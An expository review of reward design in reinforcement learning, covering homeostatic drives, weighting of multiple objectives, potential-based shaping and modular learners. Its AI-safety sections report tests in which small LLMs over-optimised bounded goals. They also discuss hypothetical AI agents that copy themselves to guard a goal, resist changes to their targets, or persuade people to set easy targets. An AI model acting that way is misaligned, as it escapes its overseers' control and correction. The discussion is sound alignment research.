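The other comparison looked at differences between individual flies, some of which mostly turn left while others mostly turn right. A reward for entropy produced about the right average bias but too little variation. DIAYN's nine runs varied much more widely, as the flies did. Each run used a different skill label throughout, which helps explain why the runs differed. The labels don't fully explain the variation, because an untrained network and another skill-learning method also had a fixed label for each run but varied far less.

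DIAYN's formula is hard to interpret as a drive inside a fly, because a fly that turns left gets no obvious benefit from being distinguishable from one that turns right. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly explores in one fairly fixed way, and that evolution favours a population whose flies explore in many different ways. If so, the formula describes what natural selection favours across flies, and no individual fly needs a drive for diversity.

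### From a good fit to a motive

Even a formula that predicts behaviour well may have rivals that predict it equally well. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that people choose goals for which they expect to do better than they had predicted. In his formula, the appeal of a goal is

appeal = actual value of pursuing the goal − current estimate of that value

In the previous section, a robot arm's success rate at lifting a cube rose from 30% to 60%. If success is worth 1 and the arm's estimate is still 0.3, lifting has an appeal of 0.3. The mastered task and the impossible one have an appeal of 0. These values are the same as for learning progress, so a preference for tasks of middling difficulty is not evidence for one formula over the other.

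The formulas do make different predictions in other cases. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. A reward for information gain would make the test attractive, because the result settles an important question. Gershman's formula makes it unattractive to someone who is too optimistic, because the result is likely to be worse than they expect. His formula fits their behavior better, although people may have other reasons for refusing the test, such as fear of living with the result.

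Brain recordings do not settle the matter either. Gershman cites a study of dopamine neurons, which probably signal errors in predicting reward. The neurons responded more strongly to informative cues than to uninformative ones, and the size of the difference predicted how much the animal preferred informative cues. As he notes, this does not show that the response caused the preference.

Some exploration may not come from a drive. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 1.3 million trials from 1,392 people in a task where exploring is worth more when more choices remain. People's choices varied more when they had more choices left. If they had been following a complicated rule, a flexible neural network might have learned it. The networks did predict choices better than the usual model, but their predictions were still less accurate when more choices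 remained. Luo and colleagues conclude that much of this variation is random. The result cannot rule out causes that the data do not contain, such as a passing thought.

An unrecorded cause can also create a correlation between two things that do not affect each other. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025), the students who spend the least time on problem sets get the highest grades. Aptitude explains both, so struggling students would not improve by working less. In Crafter, skill or enthusiasm could similarly raise both a player's empowerment and their number of achievements, even if the player had no interest in control for its own sake.

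Lange and Kording point out that an intervention can solve this problem, but more data of the same kind cannot. To test learning progress, an experimenter could control the feedback in two activities so that players get 70% right overall in both, but their success rate stays steady in one and rises from 60% to 80% in the other. The overall success rate could not explain a preference for the second activity, but both learning progress and Gershman's formula could. To separate those two explanations, the experimenter could tell some players in advance exactly how much they would improve. If they believed it, the improvement would no longer exceed their expectations, so it would no longer make the activity more appealing under Gershman's formula, but the reward for learning progress would stay the same.

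## Bodily drives as rewards for staying near a setpoint

Hunger and thirst are easier to study than a motive such as seeking learning progress, which researchers have to infer from people's choices. The body keeps its blood sugar, temperature and water content within narrow, measurable limits, a process physiologists call *homeostasis*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built a reward function on this process in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They note that theories of conditioning can be circular, explaining behavior as reward seeking while defining reward as whatever animals seek. They avoid this circularity by starting from the body's stability. The result is a mathematical version of Hull's drive reduction, combined with a modern learning algorithm.

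### Drive as a distance

The agent's *internal state* H is a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each quantity its body regulates. The *setpoint* H* lists the ideal values. The *drive* D is a distance between the two:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are for the designer to choose, and n = m = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

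reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent has a setpoint of 10 for both food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2. If only one of them is off target, the drive is then the square of the deviation. One unit of food earns the following:

| Food level | Water level | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for one unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
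| 7 | 6 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

The hungry agent in the first row gets five times as much reward for food as the nearly full agent in the second, and the full agent in the third row gets a negative reward for eating. The agent in the last row is as hungry as the first but also very thirsty, which cuts its reward for food from 5 to 1.9. It would get 5.6 for a unit of water, so it should drink first.

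These effects depend on the exponents. With straight-line distance, an agent short only of food would earn a reward of 1 per unit eaten, however hungry it was. Keramati and Gutkin show that n > m > 1 reproduces several regularities in animal behaviour, including the way hunger suppresses interest in sex. These exponents also make the agent cautious. At a food level of 7, a meal of three units earns 9, while a meal of six overshoots the setpoint by three units, the same distance the agent started below it, and earns 0. A certain meal of three units is therefore much better than a coin toss between nothing and six, although the average amount of food is the same.

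Older models calculated reward by multiplying the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal was always better. Under the drive formula, a meal of seven units would be a punishment of 7 because it would overshoot the setpoint. Offering slightly hungry animals meals of different sizes could show which formula is right.

The same meal can be a reward or a punishment depending on the agent's condition, so the agent has to track that condition as well as its location. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the agent's state into internal and external parts, which affect each other through the resources the agent consumes.

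### Why maximising the reward keeps the body stable

Call the starting drive D₀ and the drives after each step D₁, D₂ and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and one more factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change the starting drive D₀. If γ is below 1, the factor (1 − γ) is positive, so the policy with the highest return has the smallest discounted sum of drives. Seeking reward and keeping the body near its setpoint are then the same objective. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, and the algebra also holds for endless paths if the drive is bounded.

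Suppose an agent is three units short of food and can gain or lose one unit per step. It could eat three times in a row, with drives of 9, 4, 1 and 0, or first lose another unit, with drives of 9, 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the direct route has a return of 8.51 and the detour 6.19. With γ = 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero and both routes have a return of 9. The reward for coming back then fully offsets the detour's extra punishment, so an agent that doesn't discount has no reason to avoid the detour, even if it leads close to death.

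Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals discount future rewards. The explanation works only if brains reward *changes* in drive. An agent that received −D at every step would prefer the direct route without any discounting (a total of −5 against −30). Still, their theory makes the testable prediction that an animal offered one outcome that reduces its drive and another that increases it should take the helpful one first.

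### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory did not explain well how animals prepare for a need they do not yet have. In a 1980 experiment, John Mansfield and Christopher Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same distinctive cue. The temperature drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

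Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that sees the cue and either starts a warming response or does nothing. The ethanol arrives an hour later in either case. The agent loses some reward at first if it warms up, because this moves it away from its setpoint, but it loses more by doing nothing once the ethanol acts. On average, the 500 simulated agents chose to warm up more often with training, and their temperature dropped less. When the simulation left out the ethanol, the temperature overshot, as it had in the rats.

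The agent had only two options, one of them correct, so the simulation shows little more than that the theory can accommodate anticipation. A rival theory, *allostasis*, holds that the cue shifts the setpoint and reflexes then move the body toward it. Keramati and Gutkin propose distinguishing the theories by testing whether an animal can learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. Their theory implies that it can, while on their reading allostasis allows only reflexes.

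Another old puzzle for Hull's theory was that food injected into a vein is not rewarding, though it reduces the need. Thirsty animals also learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much food or drink will reduce the need, and calculates the reward from that estimate without waiting for digestion. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nutritious but has no nutritional value.

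They model very tasty food by adding a constant T to the reward for eating it. In the example above, a full agent loses 1 by eating another unit. With T = 2 it gains 1, and it stops only at a level of 11, where it would lose 3 and gain 2 by eating another unit. With a squared drive, adding T has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the portion size. For the same reason, adding a separate reward for charging to a robot's homeostatic reward will make the robot overcharge.

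An agent also has to learn which internal states are dangerous without dying in them. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its setpoint with no prior knowledge and moved up or down by one unit per step. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Deviations stayed limited because each step away from the setpoint is punished immediately, and a long run of such steps by chance is unlikely. This protection depends on small steps, so it does not extend to dangers like cliffs, where a single step can be fatal.

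### Bodies that run down

In the 2014 theory, the internal state stays put when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reaches its setpoint once can stop acting for good. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, gave the agent a body that changes all the time. It uses up resources, gets tired and must rest, and chance events can also affect it. Time is continuous, so the sum of drives becomes an integral:

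expected deviation = E ∫ γ^(s−t) D(s) ds, from the present time t onwards

The agent does not know in advance how its body works, so it learns this with neural networks while exploring. It uses what it has learned to choose actions that keep the integral small. Laurencon and colleagues show that the equivalence between reward and stability also holds in continuous time, and their simulated agent learned behaviour that helped it survive.

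In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) also had the agent learn to walk. Their simulated animal has four legs and eight joints, and lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls. Each colour supplies a different nutrient. Both nutrients have a setpoint of 0 and drain away steadily, and the animal dies if either goes below −1 or above 1. Without food it would last about five and a half minutes. Drive is the sum of the two squared deviations from the setpoints, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting the body. With this version of drive, a shortage of red does not reduce the reward for eating blue, but eating the colour in shorter supply still brings a larger reward. After about 150 million steps of training, the animals walked to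 food and picked the colour they were short of.

The researchers then borrowed a test from nutritional biology. They gave the trained animal only one kind of food with a fixed, unbalanced mixture of nutrients, so that it had to eat too much of one or too little of the other. Suppose an animal needs 100 units of each nutrient and its only food contains two parts red to one part blue. Biologists have described three ways of compromising, all of them seen in locusts:

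| Pattern | Red eaten | Blue eaten | How the animal decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 120 | 60 | Total intake is as near the target as this food allows |
| Equal distance | 133 | 67 | The excess of red equals the shortage of blue |
| No interaction | 200 | 100 | Blue reaches its target, whatever happens to red |

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns by changing the metabolism while keeping the same reward formula. Animals whose two nutrients were independent showed the closest-distance pattern, though they ate too much when the food was mostly red. Animals whose bodies could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other showed the equal-distance pattern, and animals whose bodies did not respond to deviations in red showed no interaction.

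They then kept the ordinary metabolism and changed the *drive weights*, which set how much each drive counts. The weights for blue and red always added up to 2, and their ratio ran from 1:1 to 16:1 in favour of blue. As the ratio rose, the animals let red drift further from its setpoint, and their eating moved from the closest-distance pattern towards no interaction. So animals with the same body in the same field can have measurably different habits because of their weights alone. The animals did no further learning during the test and each session lasted under seven minutes, so these habits had little chance to change. The averages also leave out foods on which too few animals survived.

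### Attention to needs, and the needs of others

Novelty and social contact have no obvious setpoint, and Keramati and Gutkin name them as a key challenge for their theory. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) approaches the social part by linking the internal states of agents that can share food. If a partner's hunger raises an agent's own drive, feeding the partner is rewarding under the same formula. In another design, an agent can observe its partner's condition, but observing alone does not change its reward. Agents in bad condition also find it harder to recover, so the effects of neglect compound.

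In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026), the agent has a limited budget of attention for interoception, the sensing of its own body, and gives most of it to the most pressing need. This roughly doubled survival compared with an agent that spread the same budget evenly. The advantage held when the layout of the world changed and when the agent's model of the world broke down, because its estimate of its bodily state does not depend on that model. The rule for allocating attention is hand-written, so it remains open whether an agent would learn it.

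That agent uses *active inference*, a neuroscience framework in which an agent acts to make its sensations match what it expects, such as a normal body temperature. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their own theory. If an animal's internal states have probabilities proportional to e^(−D), the drive D equals the surprisal of the present state, apart from a constant. This agent therefore loses reward for surprisal, which a curious agent would be rewarded for. Its expectations about the body come from evolution or a designer rather than learning, so a starving animal cannot reduce its drive by getting used to starvation.

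*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes letting the agent's bodily condition govern how much the agent explores and which goals it sets, rather than adding another drive to the reward.

### Enough and more

With a setpoint, too much is as bad as too little, which is unusual for a reward function. Suppose a factory agent has to make 100 paperclips. The table compares four rewards, where x is the number it makes.

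| Reward | 90 clips | 100 clips | 110 clips | 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded: x | 90 | 100 | 110 | 1,000 |
| Diminishing returns: log₁₀ x | 1.95 | 2 | 2.04 | 3 |
| Penalty for shortage only | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setpoint: −(x − 100)² | −100 | 0 | −100 | −810,000 |

The first two always favour more clips, although under the second each extra clip adds less. The third gives the agent no reason to continue after 100 but doesn't discourage it either. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses the example of a sated agent, which would not deliberately make itself hungry again, to distinguish this one-sided penalty from a true setpoint. Under a two-sided drive, an overfed agent earns reward by working off the excess.

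Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, thinks that designers should give AI systems goals of the last kind. The standard worry about a powerful system is that it will pursue one goal without limit, as in the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes many goals at once, each with its own target and weight:

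reward = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Squaring makes one large failure worse than many small ones. With equal weights, one goal that is off by 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while ten goals that are each off by 1 add 10 in total. The agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one goal by overdoing another, and it can rest when all its goals are close to their targets. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that animals routinely balance many objectives, whereas engineers mostly combine them in a single weighted formula and have trouble getting the balance right.

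In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built eight small grid worlds to test agents for failures of this kind, such as pushing a bounded goal past its target or using up a shared resource. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a simpler version without a grid, in runs of 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target by choosing how much to consume at each step, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. After each step, the model read the new value and its reward. Both models mostly kept the quantity near the target.

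The models often failed when they had to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100 each. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near 100 for about forty steps, then kept consuming the second even though it was already too high, and ended 227 above the target. In another run, it consumed 5 more units at almost every step than at the one before, reaching 325 units per step, and finished 10,978 above the target. The reward, which was shown to the model, got worse with each of these steps.

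Another task required dividing ten units between two goals at each step. Both goals had diminishing returns, so an even split was best. For example, if the reward were the sum of the square roots of the two shares, an even split would give about 4.5, while putting all ten units into one goal would give about 3.2. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a roughly even split, but from the eleventh step it gave all ten units to the first goal. A hint that balance was necessary improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

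*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier account of the same work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. The researchers suspect that the models began copying their own recent answers, or that training on simple sums of rewards had taught them to maximise a single goal. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They cover two small models from 2024, and the paper gives examples of failures but no failure rates, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

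The tests are also only indirect evidence about the proposal, because these models were not trained on a homeostatic reward. They were given a description of the goals and then lost track of them, which shows that stating a bounded goal in words is not enough to produce bounded behaviour. The tests don't show whether training on such a reward would do better, though the simulated animals of Yoshida and colleagues suggest that it can in a small world with two needs.

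### Guarding the setpoint

A bounded goal can still lead an AI to take extreme measures. A commenter on Pihlakas's post imagined a lazy AI that does no more than necessary to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It could copy its program with the laziness removed, and the copy would build an impenetrable fortress around the bin to raise the chance of having 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

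The squared penalty makes this worse by giving a powerful agent more reason to eliminate small risks, just as it makes an animal avoid risky meals. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a thief takes all 100 clips. The loss would be 100² = 10,000, so the expected loss is 0.01, and a wall that prevents the theft is worth building if it reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.01. Without squaring, the expected loss would be a hundred times smaller. By the equivalence theorem, the agent's objective also includes all future deviations, not just the present one.

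Pihlakas replied that an agent should never have a single goal, and that an enormous wall would use up resources its other goals need. He added that the agent would also be responsible for what its copies did, and that someone presumably wants to collect the paperclips, so keeping the number at 100 forever misreads the task. He regards homeostatic goals as necessary for safety but not sufficient. His answer works to the extent that the agent's other goals cover the harm the wall would do, since the agent has no reason to consider any harm its designers left out. Another commenter found the approach promising for agents of roughly human ability and speed that cannot make many copies of themselves.

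Pihlakas also expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more easily, since a content agent has little reason to resist new targets. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this. An agent that judges the future by its present target of 100 clips would expect a change to 200 to cause a large deviation, so it would have reason to prevent the change. An agent rewarded for being close to whatever the target is at the time would gain by persuading people to set easy targets. Pihlakas lists both problems as unsolved, along with unreachable targets, which might take up all of an agent's effort because they always remain the furthest from being met.

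## Combining several drives in one agent

The simulated animals of Yoshida and colleagues had only two nutrients to balance. A household robot would have more to deal with. The same researchers list charging, temperature control, housework and replacing parts, all of which it must manage with a single body. The usual method is to calculate a reward for each drive and add them up:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

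Here r₁ is the reward from one drive and w₁ is its drive weight. The corridor robot's β was such a weight, with the task's weight fixed at 1. The weights determine how much of one drive's reward is worth giving up for another's. If energy has a weight of 2 and novelty a weight of 1, the agent gains by giving up one unit of energy reward for more than two units of novelty reward.

### Weights depend on units

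Suppose a robot can spend ten minutes charging, which adds 20% to its battery, or exploring a new room, which gains it 3 bits of information. Both drives have a weight of 1. If the designer measures charge as a fraction of a full battery, charging earns 0.2 and exploring earns 3, so the robot explores. If the designer measures charge in per cent, charging earns 20, so the robot charges. Changing the unit has the same effect as raising the charging drive's weight from 1 to 100. If the drive were squared, the change would multiply the charging reward by 10,000.

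Equal weights therefore don't mean that two needs matter equally. How often each reward occurs also matters. A novelty bonus of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over a thousand steps, ten times a single task reward of 1.

Designers often divide each reward by its recent standard deviation to put them all on a similar scale. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that rescaling the game's reward this way improved an agent with random network distillation. However, Belikov points out that rescaling novelty using only the latest batch of experience magnifies small differences between nearly identical episodes. The agent can then keep receiving a full-sized bonus while it explores less and less.

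### Compromises that no weights will select

Even with sensible units, a weighted sum can rule out reasonable behaviour. Suppose an animal has three policies, each scored from 0 to 10 on how well it meets the need for food and, separately, the need for safety. The last three columns give the weighted total for different food weights, with the food and safety weights summing to 1.

| Policy | Food | Safety | Food weight 0.3 | Food weight 0.5 | Food weight 0.7 |
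|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt in the open | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Forage near the burrow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Foraging near the burrow is an efficient compromise, because neither of the other policies improves on it for one need without doing worse on the other. But its weighted total is 4 whatever the weights are, and one of the extremes always gets at least 5, so a designer can't produce the compromise by adjusting the weights. As the food weight passes 0.5, the animal switches from never leaving the burrow to always hunting in the open.

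An animal that hunts on half of its days and hides on the others averages 5 on both needs, which beats foraging if only averages count. But alternating does not help much if a single day in the open can be fatal. Another solution is to make the reward a nonlinear function of the needs, as with the squared drives in the previous section. If both needs have a setpoint of 10, foraging has a squared shortfall of 36 + 36 = 72, while hunting and hiding each have 100, so foraging becomes the best policy. A designer can also rank the needs strictly, as the next section, on Maslow's hierarchy, describes.

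### Choosing the weight of a bonus

The choice is simpler if one reward is the real goal and the other only helps the agent reach it. Curiosity and novelty rewards are usually used this way, but a single fixed weight still doesn't suit every task. In a small navigation game, Chen and colleagues put the task reward at the top of the map and scattered dots along a corridor at the bottom. The dots moved every episode, so the agent could keep earning a novelty bonus there. An agent with a fixed weight on this bonus was distracted by the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus. In Atari games, a bonus about as large as the game's own reward greatly improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge.

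The simplest remedy is to start with a high weight on the bonus and lower it by the same amount in each round of training until it reaches a minimum. The idea is that an agent should explore first and use what it has found later. But the designer has to fix the schedule in advance, and an agent that reaches a new part of a game late in training gets little bonus for exploring it.

Agent57 chooses the novelty weight while it runs. It learns 32 policies, each with its own novelty weight β and discount factor γ. Policies with a high β have a lower γ, because novelty rewards come often and the agent doesn't need to look far ahead for them. The discount factors run from 0.99, at which a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing, to 0.9999, at which it keeps about 90% of its value.

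A *bandit*, a program that repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns which gives the most reward, selects one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode. It adds each policy's average game score over recent episodes to a bonus that shrinks the more often it has picked that policy. It usually picks the policy with the highest total, but sometimes picks at random. In the copies of the agent that gather experience, the bandit uses only the last 160 episodes, because older scores come from policies that have since changed. The totals don't include rewards for novelty, so the bandit favours a high β only where exploring leads to more points.

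In James Bond and Gravitar, the preferred policy shifted during training from exploring with a short horizon to collecting points with a long one. In Hero, a high novelty weight (β) stayed best for almost all of training. Agent57 beat the human benchmark in 57 games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up, but the bandit was only one of several changes. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also added a bandit to an agent with no novelty reward, so the bandit could choose only the discount factor. That agent then beat the benchmark in 54 games instead of 52, and on ten difficult games it gained more from the bandit than a version of Never Give Up did. Much of the bandit's benefit may therefore come from choosing the horizon rather than the novelty weight.

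Chen and colleagues' own method allows the agent to pursue the bonus as long as this costs it no task reward. Nobody knows in advance how much task reward is possible, so the method trains two policies together. One learns from the task reward alone. The other learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and the program adjusts α by comparing how much task reward the two policies earn:

new α = old α − step size × (task return of the mixed policy − task return of the task-only policy)

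When α is 1, the bonus counts half as much as the task reward. If the mixed policy earns 6 from the task, the task-only policy earns 10 and the step size is 0.5, α rises to 3 and the bonus counts a quarter as much as the task reward. If the mixed policy earns more from the task than the task-only policy, α falls and the bonus counts for more.

In the navigation game, α fell for about half a million steps while the agent searched, then rose once it had found the reward. α also rose over time in most Atari games, as it would under a fading schedule, but in Carnival it fell late in training, at the same time as the score jumped.

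Chen and colleagues compared methods by estimating the chance that a run with one method outscores a run with another on the same game, averaged over 61 Atari games. An agent with a fixed bonus had a 49% chance of beating one with no bonus, so on average the fixed bonus didn't help. An agent with the adjustable bonus had a 65% chance of beating one with no bonus and a 59% chance of beating one with the faded bonus. On games where a fixed bonus already helped, the adjustable bonus scored about the same as a fixed bonus with rescaled game rewards. The gains were less consistent when the researchers replaced random network distillation with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, possibly because the starting value of α and the step size need tuning for each kind of bonus.

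The bandit and the constraint both evaluate a bonus by the task reward it leads to. They can't be used to decide how much weight hunger should get relative to safety, because neither need is a means to the other.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can also choose a bonus that is harmless at any weight, though most bonuses are not. Suppose the corridor robot gets an extra reward of 1 for every move to the right, with γ = 0.9 and no time limit. In cell 9, next to the charger, it can finish and collect 1 for the move and 1 for the charger, a return of 2. It can also step left and right forever, for a return of 4.7. The best policy is therefore to never reach the charger, even though the bonus was meant to lead the robot there.

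Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number φ, its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for a move is

extra reward = γφ(next state) − φ(present state)

Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = −φ(s₀)

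Every potential after the first cancels, provided the potentials are bounded and the potential is zero where an episode ends. The first depends only on the starting state, so all policies receive the same total and their ranking doesn't change.

Let φ be minus the number of cells between the robot and the charger. From cell 9, reaching the charger now earns an extra 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1. Stepping left earns an extra −0.8 and stepping back earns 1.1, and repeating these two steps forever also has a discounted total of 1. With the charger's own reward included, reaching the charger is better, with a return of 2 compared with 1 for going back and forth. The extra reward still guides the robot from its first steps, because moving right from cell 2 earns 1.7 and moving left earns −0.1.

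Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* later showed that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates include the potentials. The potential is thus a hint about where rewards are likely to be, and experience can overwrite it.

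A novelty bonus doesn't fit this form directly, because a room stops being new once the agent has visited it. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on the agent's whole history. In one of their tests, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and the potential was the number of different levers tried so far. After the agent has tried 40 levers, with γ = 0.9, pulling a new one gives a bonus of 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1 and pulling an old one gives −4, so the bonus favors new levers. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives −10 and the bonus no longer affects its choice.

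They prove that a bonus of this kind eventually leaves the agent with an almost optimal policy, provided the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and then it can favour one policy over another by only a tiny amount. In the experiment, the agent tried more levers than without a bonus and still settled on the right one. An agent with a bonus for varied pulls, which has no such guarantee, kept switching between the right lever and the others.

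In Mountain Car, a standard test, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. The agent loses 1 point per step until it gets there. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses:

- When they paid the agent for its present distance from the valley floor, it learned to avoid the flag, because finishing would have ended the payments.
- When they used the same distance as an ordinary potential, the best policy stayed the same but the agent learned no faster. The car probably lost too much reward each time it rolled back.
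- When they used the greatest distance the car had reached so far as the potential, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner.

The guarantee therefore covers only where learning ends up. How much a bonus helps along the way depends on the potential.

Lidayan and colleagues also describe how to convert a curiosity reward into a potential-based one. One potential is the best accuracy the agent's forward model has reached on a fixed set of test cases, which can't keep rising while the agent watches a noisy television. Another is the prediction error of a fixed model, which encourages the agent to move towards unfamiliar states but gives it no extra reward for staying there.

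### Why hunger is more than a hint

The drive-reduction reward of the previous section, D(before) − D(after), looks like a shaping reward with φ = −D. The shaping reward would be D(before) − γD(after), so the two differ by one term:

drive reduction = shaping reward − (1 − γ) × D(after)

With γ = 1 the last term is zero, and drive reduction is pure shaping. With γ = 0.9 the agent also receives a penalty at every step equal to a tenth of its remaining drive. The shaping part cannot change which policy is best, so the drive affects the best policy only through this penalty.

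In the previous section, the agent that was three units short of food got a higher return by going straight back to its setpoint than by taking the detour through deeper hunger. With the pure shaping reward, both routes would have a return of 9, even with γ = 0.9, so the agent would have no reason to give up any task reward for a meal. Shaping therefore suits a drive that serves some other goal, but not a need that is meant to matter in its own right.

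### One learner or one for each need

An agent can also train a separate learner on each reward, rather than one learner on their sum, and add the learners' value estimates to choose an action. Agent57 does this with its two rewards, one for game score and one for novelty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a game in which the episode ends when the agent reaches a coin, for a reward of 1. The highest-scoring policy goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty avoids it and visits every other square. When one network estimated values for the whole family of policies, even the policy that gave novelty no weight (β = 0) struggled to reach the coin once the family included large novelty weights. Using two separate networks made the agent much less sensitive to these weights. In theory both versions have the same objective, so the split only makes it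 easier to learn.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated animal with four needs and a learner for each. The animal lives in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It sees only the nine squares around it and its four internal levels. Each level has a setpoint of 5, starts at 0.5 and drops by 0.004 per step. The animal has a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

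In the modular version, each learner receives a reward only for its own need and estimates the value of each move. If the food learner values left at 3 and right at 1, and the water learner values them at 0 and 4, the totals are 3 for left and 5 for right, so the animal goes right. The other version has one learner with a reward for the combined drive. Each version has about 1.09 million weights in total, and both use γ = 0.5, the setting at which the single learner did best.

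The single learner needed a long period of random moves at the start and did better the longer this lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others. For example, while the agent walks to water, the food learner gains experience of places it would not have led the agent to.

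Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels near the setpoint, while the single learner's other levels drifted and did not clearly recover. In a follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the team found that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew.

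The two versions differed in their rewards as well as in the number of learners. With the combined drive, severe thirst reduces the reward for food, as in the previous section, but in the modular agent it doesn't affect the food learner's reward. Some of the modular agent's advantage may come from this simpler reward. A single learner with a plain sum of the four separate rewards would have been a useful third case.

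If an agent has a separate learner for each objective, a designer can change the objectives' priorities without retraining the agent. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, built such an agent for a simple two-dimensional game.

Adding up the learners' estimates brings back the problem of units in a worse form. In Dulberg and colleagues' grid, all four learners use the same formula, setpoint and scale. Learners built by different people for different purposes have no such common scale. Suppose a food learner counts each berry as 1 and expects 10 berries on the left and 2 on the right. A safety learner counts being eaten as −1 and expects a wolf on the left. The sums are 9 for left and 2 for right, so the agent goes left, where the wolf is. Both learners' estimates are correct, but neither learner specifies how to weigh berries against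 being eaten.

Letting the learners vote avoids the question of scale, but a vote doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Food and safety would tie here whether the threat was a wolf or a mild draught. Another learner could adjust the weight of each need, an option Dulberg and colleagues leave to future work (a later section covers agents that learn their own weights). That learner would also need a reward, so someone would still have to decide what counts as doing well for the agent as a whole.

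### Drives that make up for each other's faults

Belikov proposes choosing drives so that each one prevents a typical failure of another, whereas designers usually treat them as competitors for the agent's time. In his clearest example, an agent with the reward for distinct skills starts in the middle of a circular area and observes its position. It can earn the full reward by moving only a short way from the centre, in a different direction for each skill. Adding a novelty reward gives it a reason to go further out while keeping the skills distinct.

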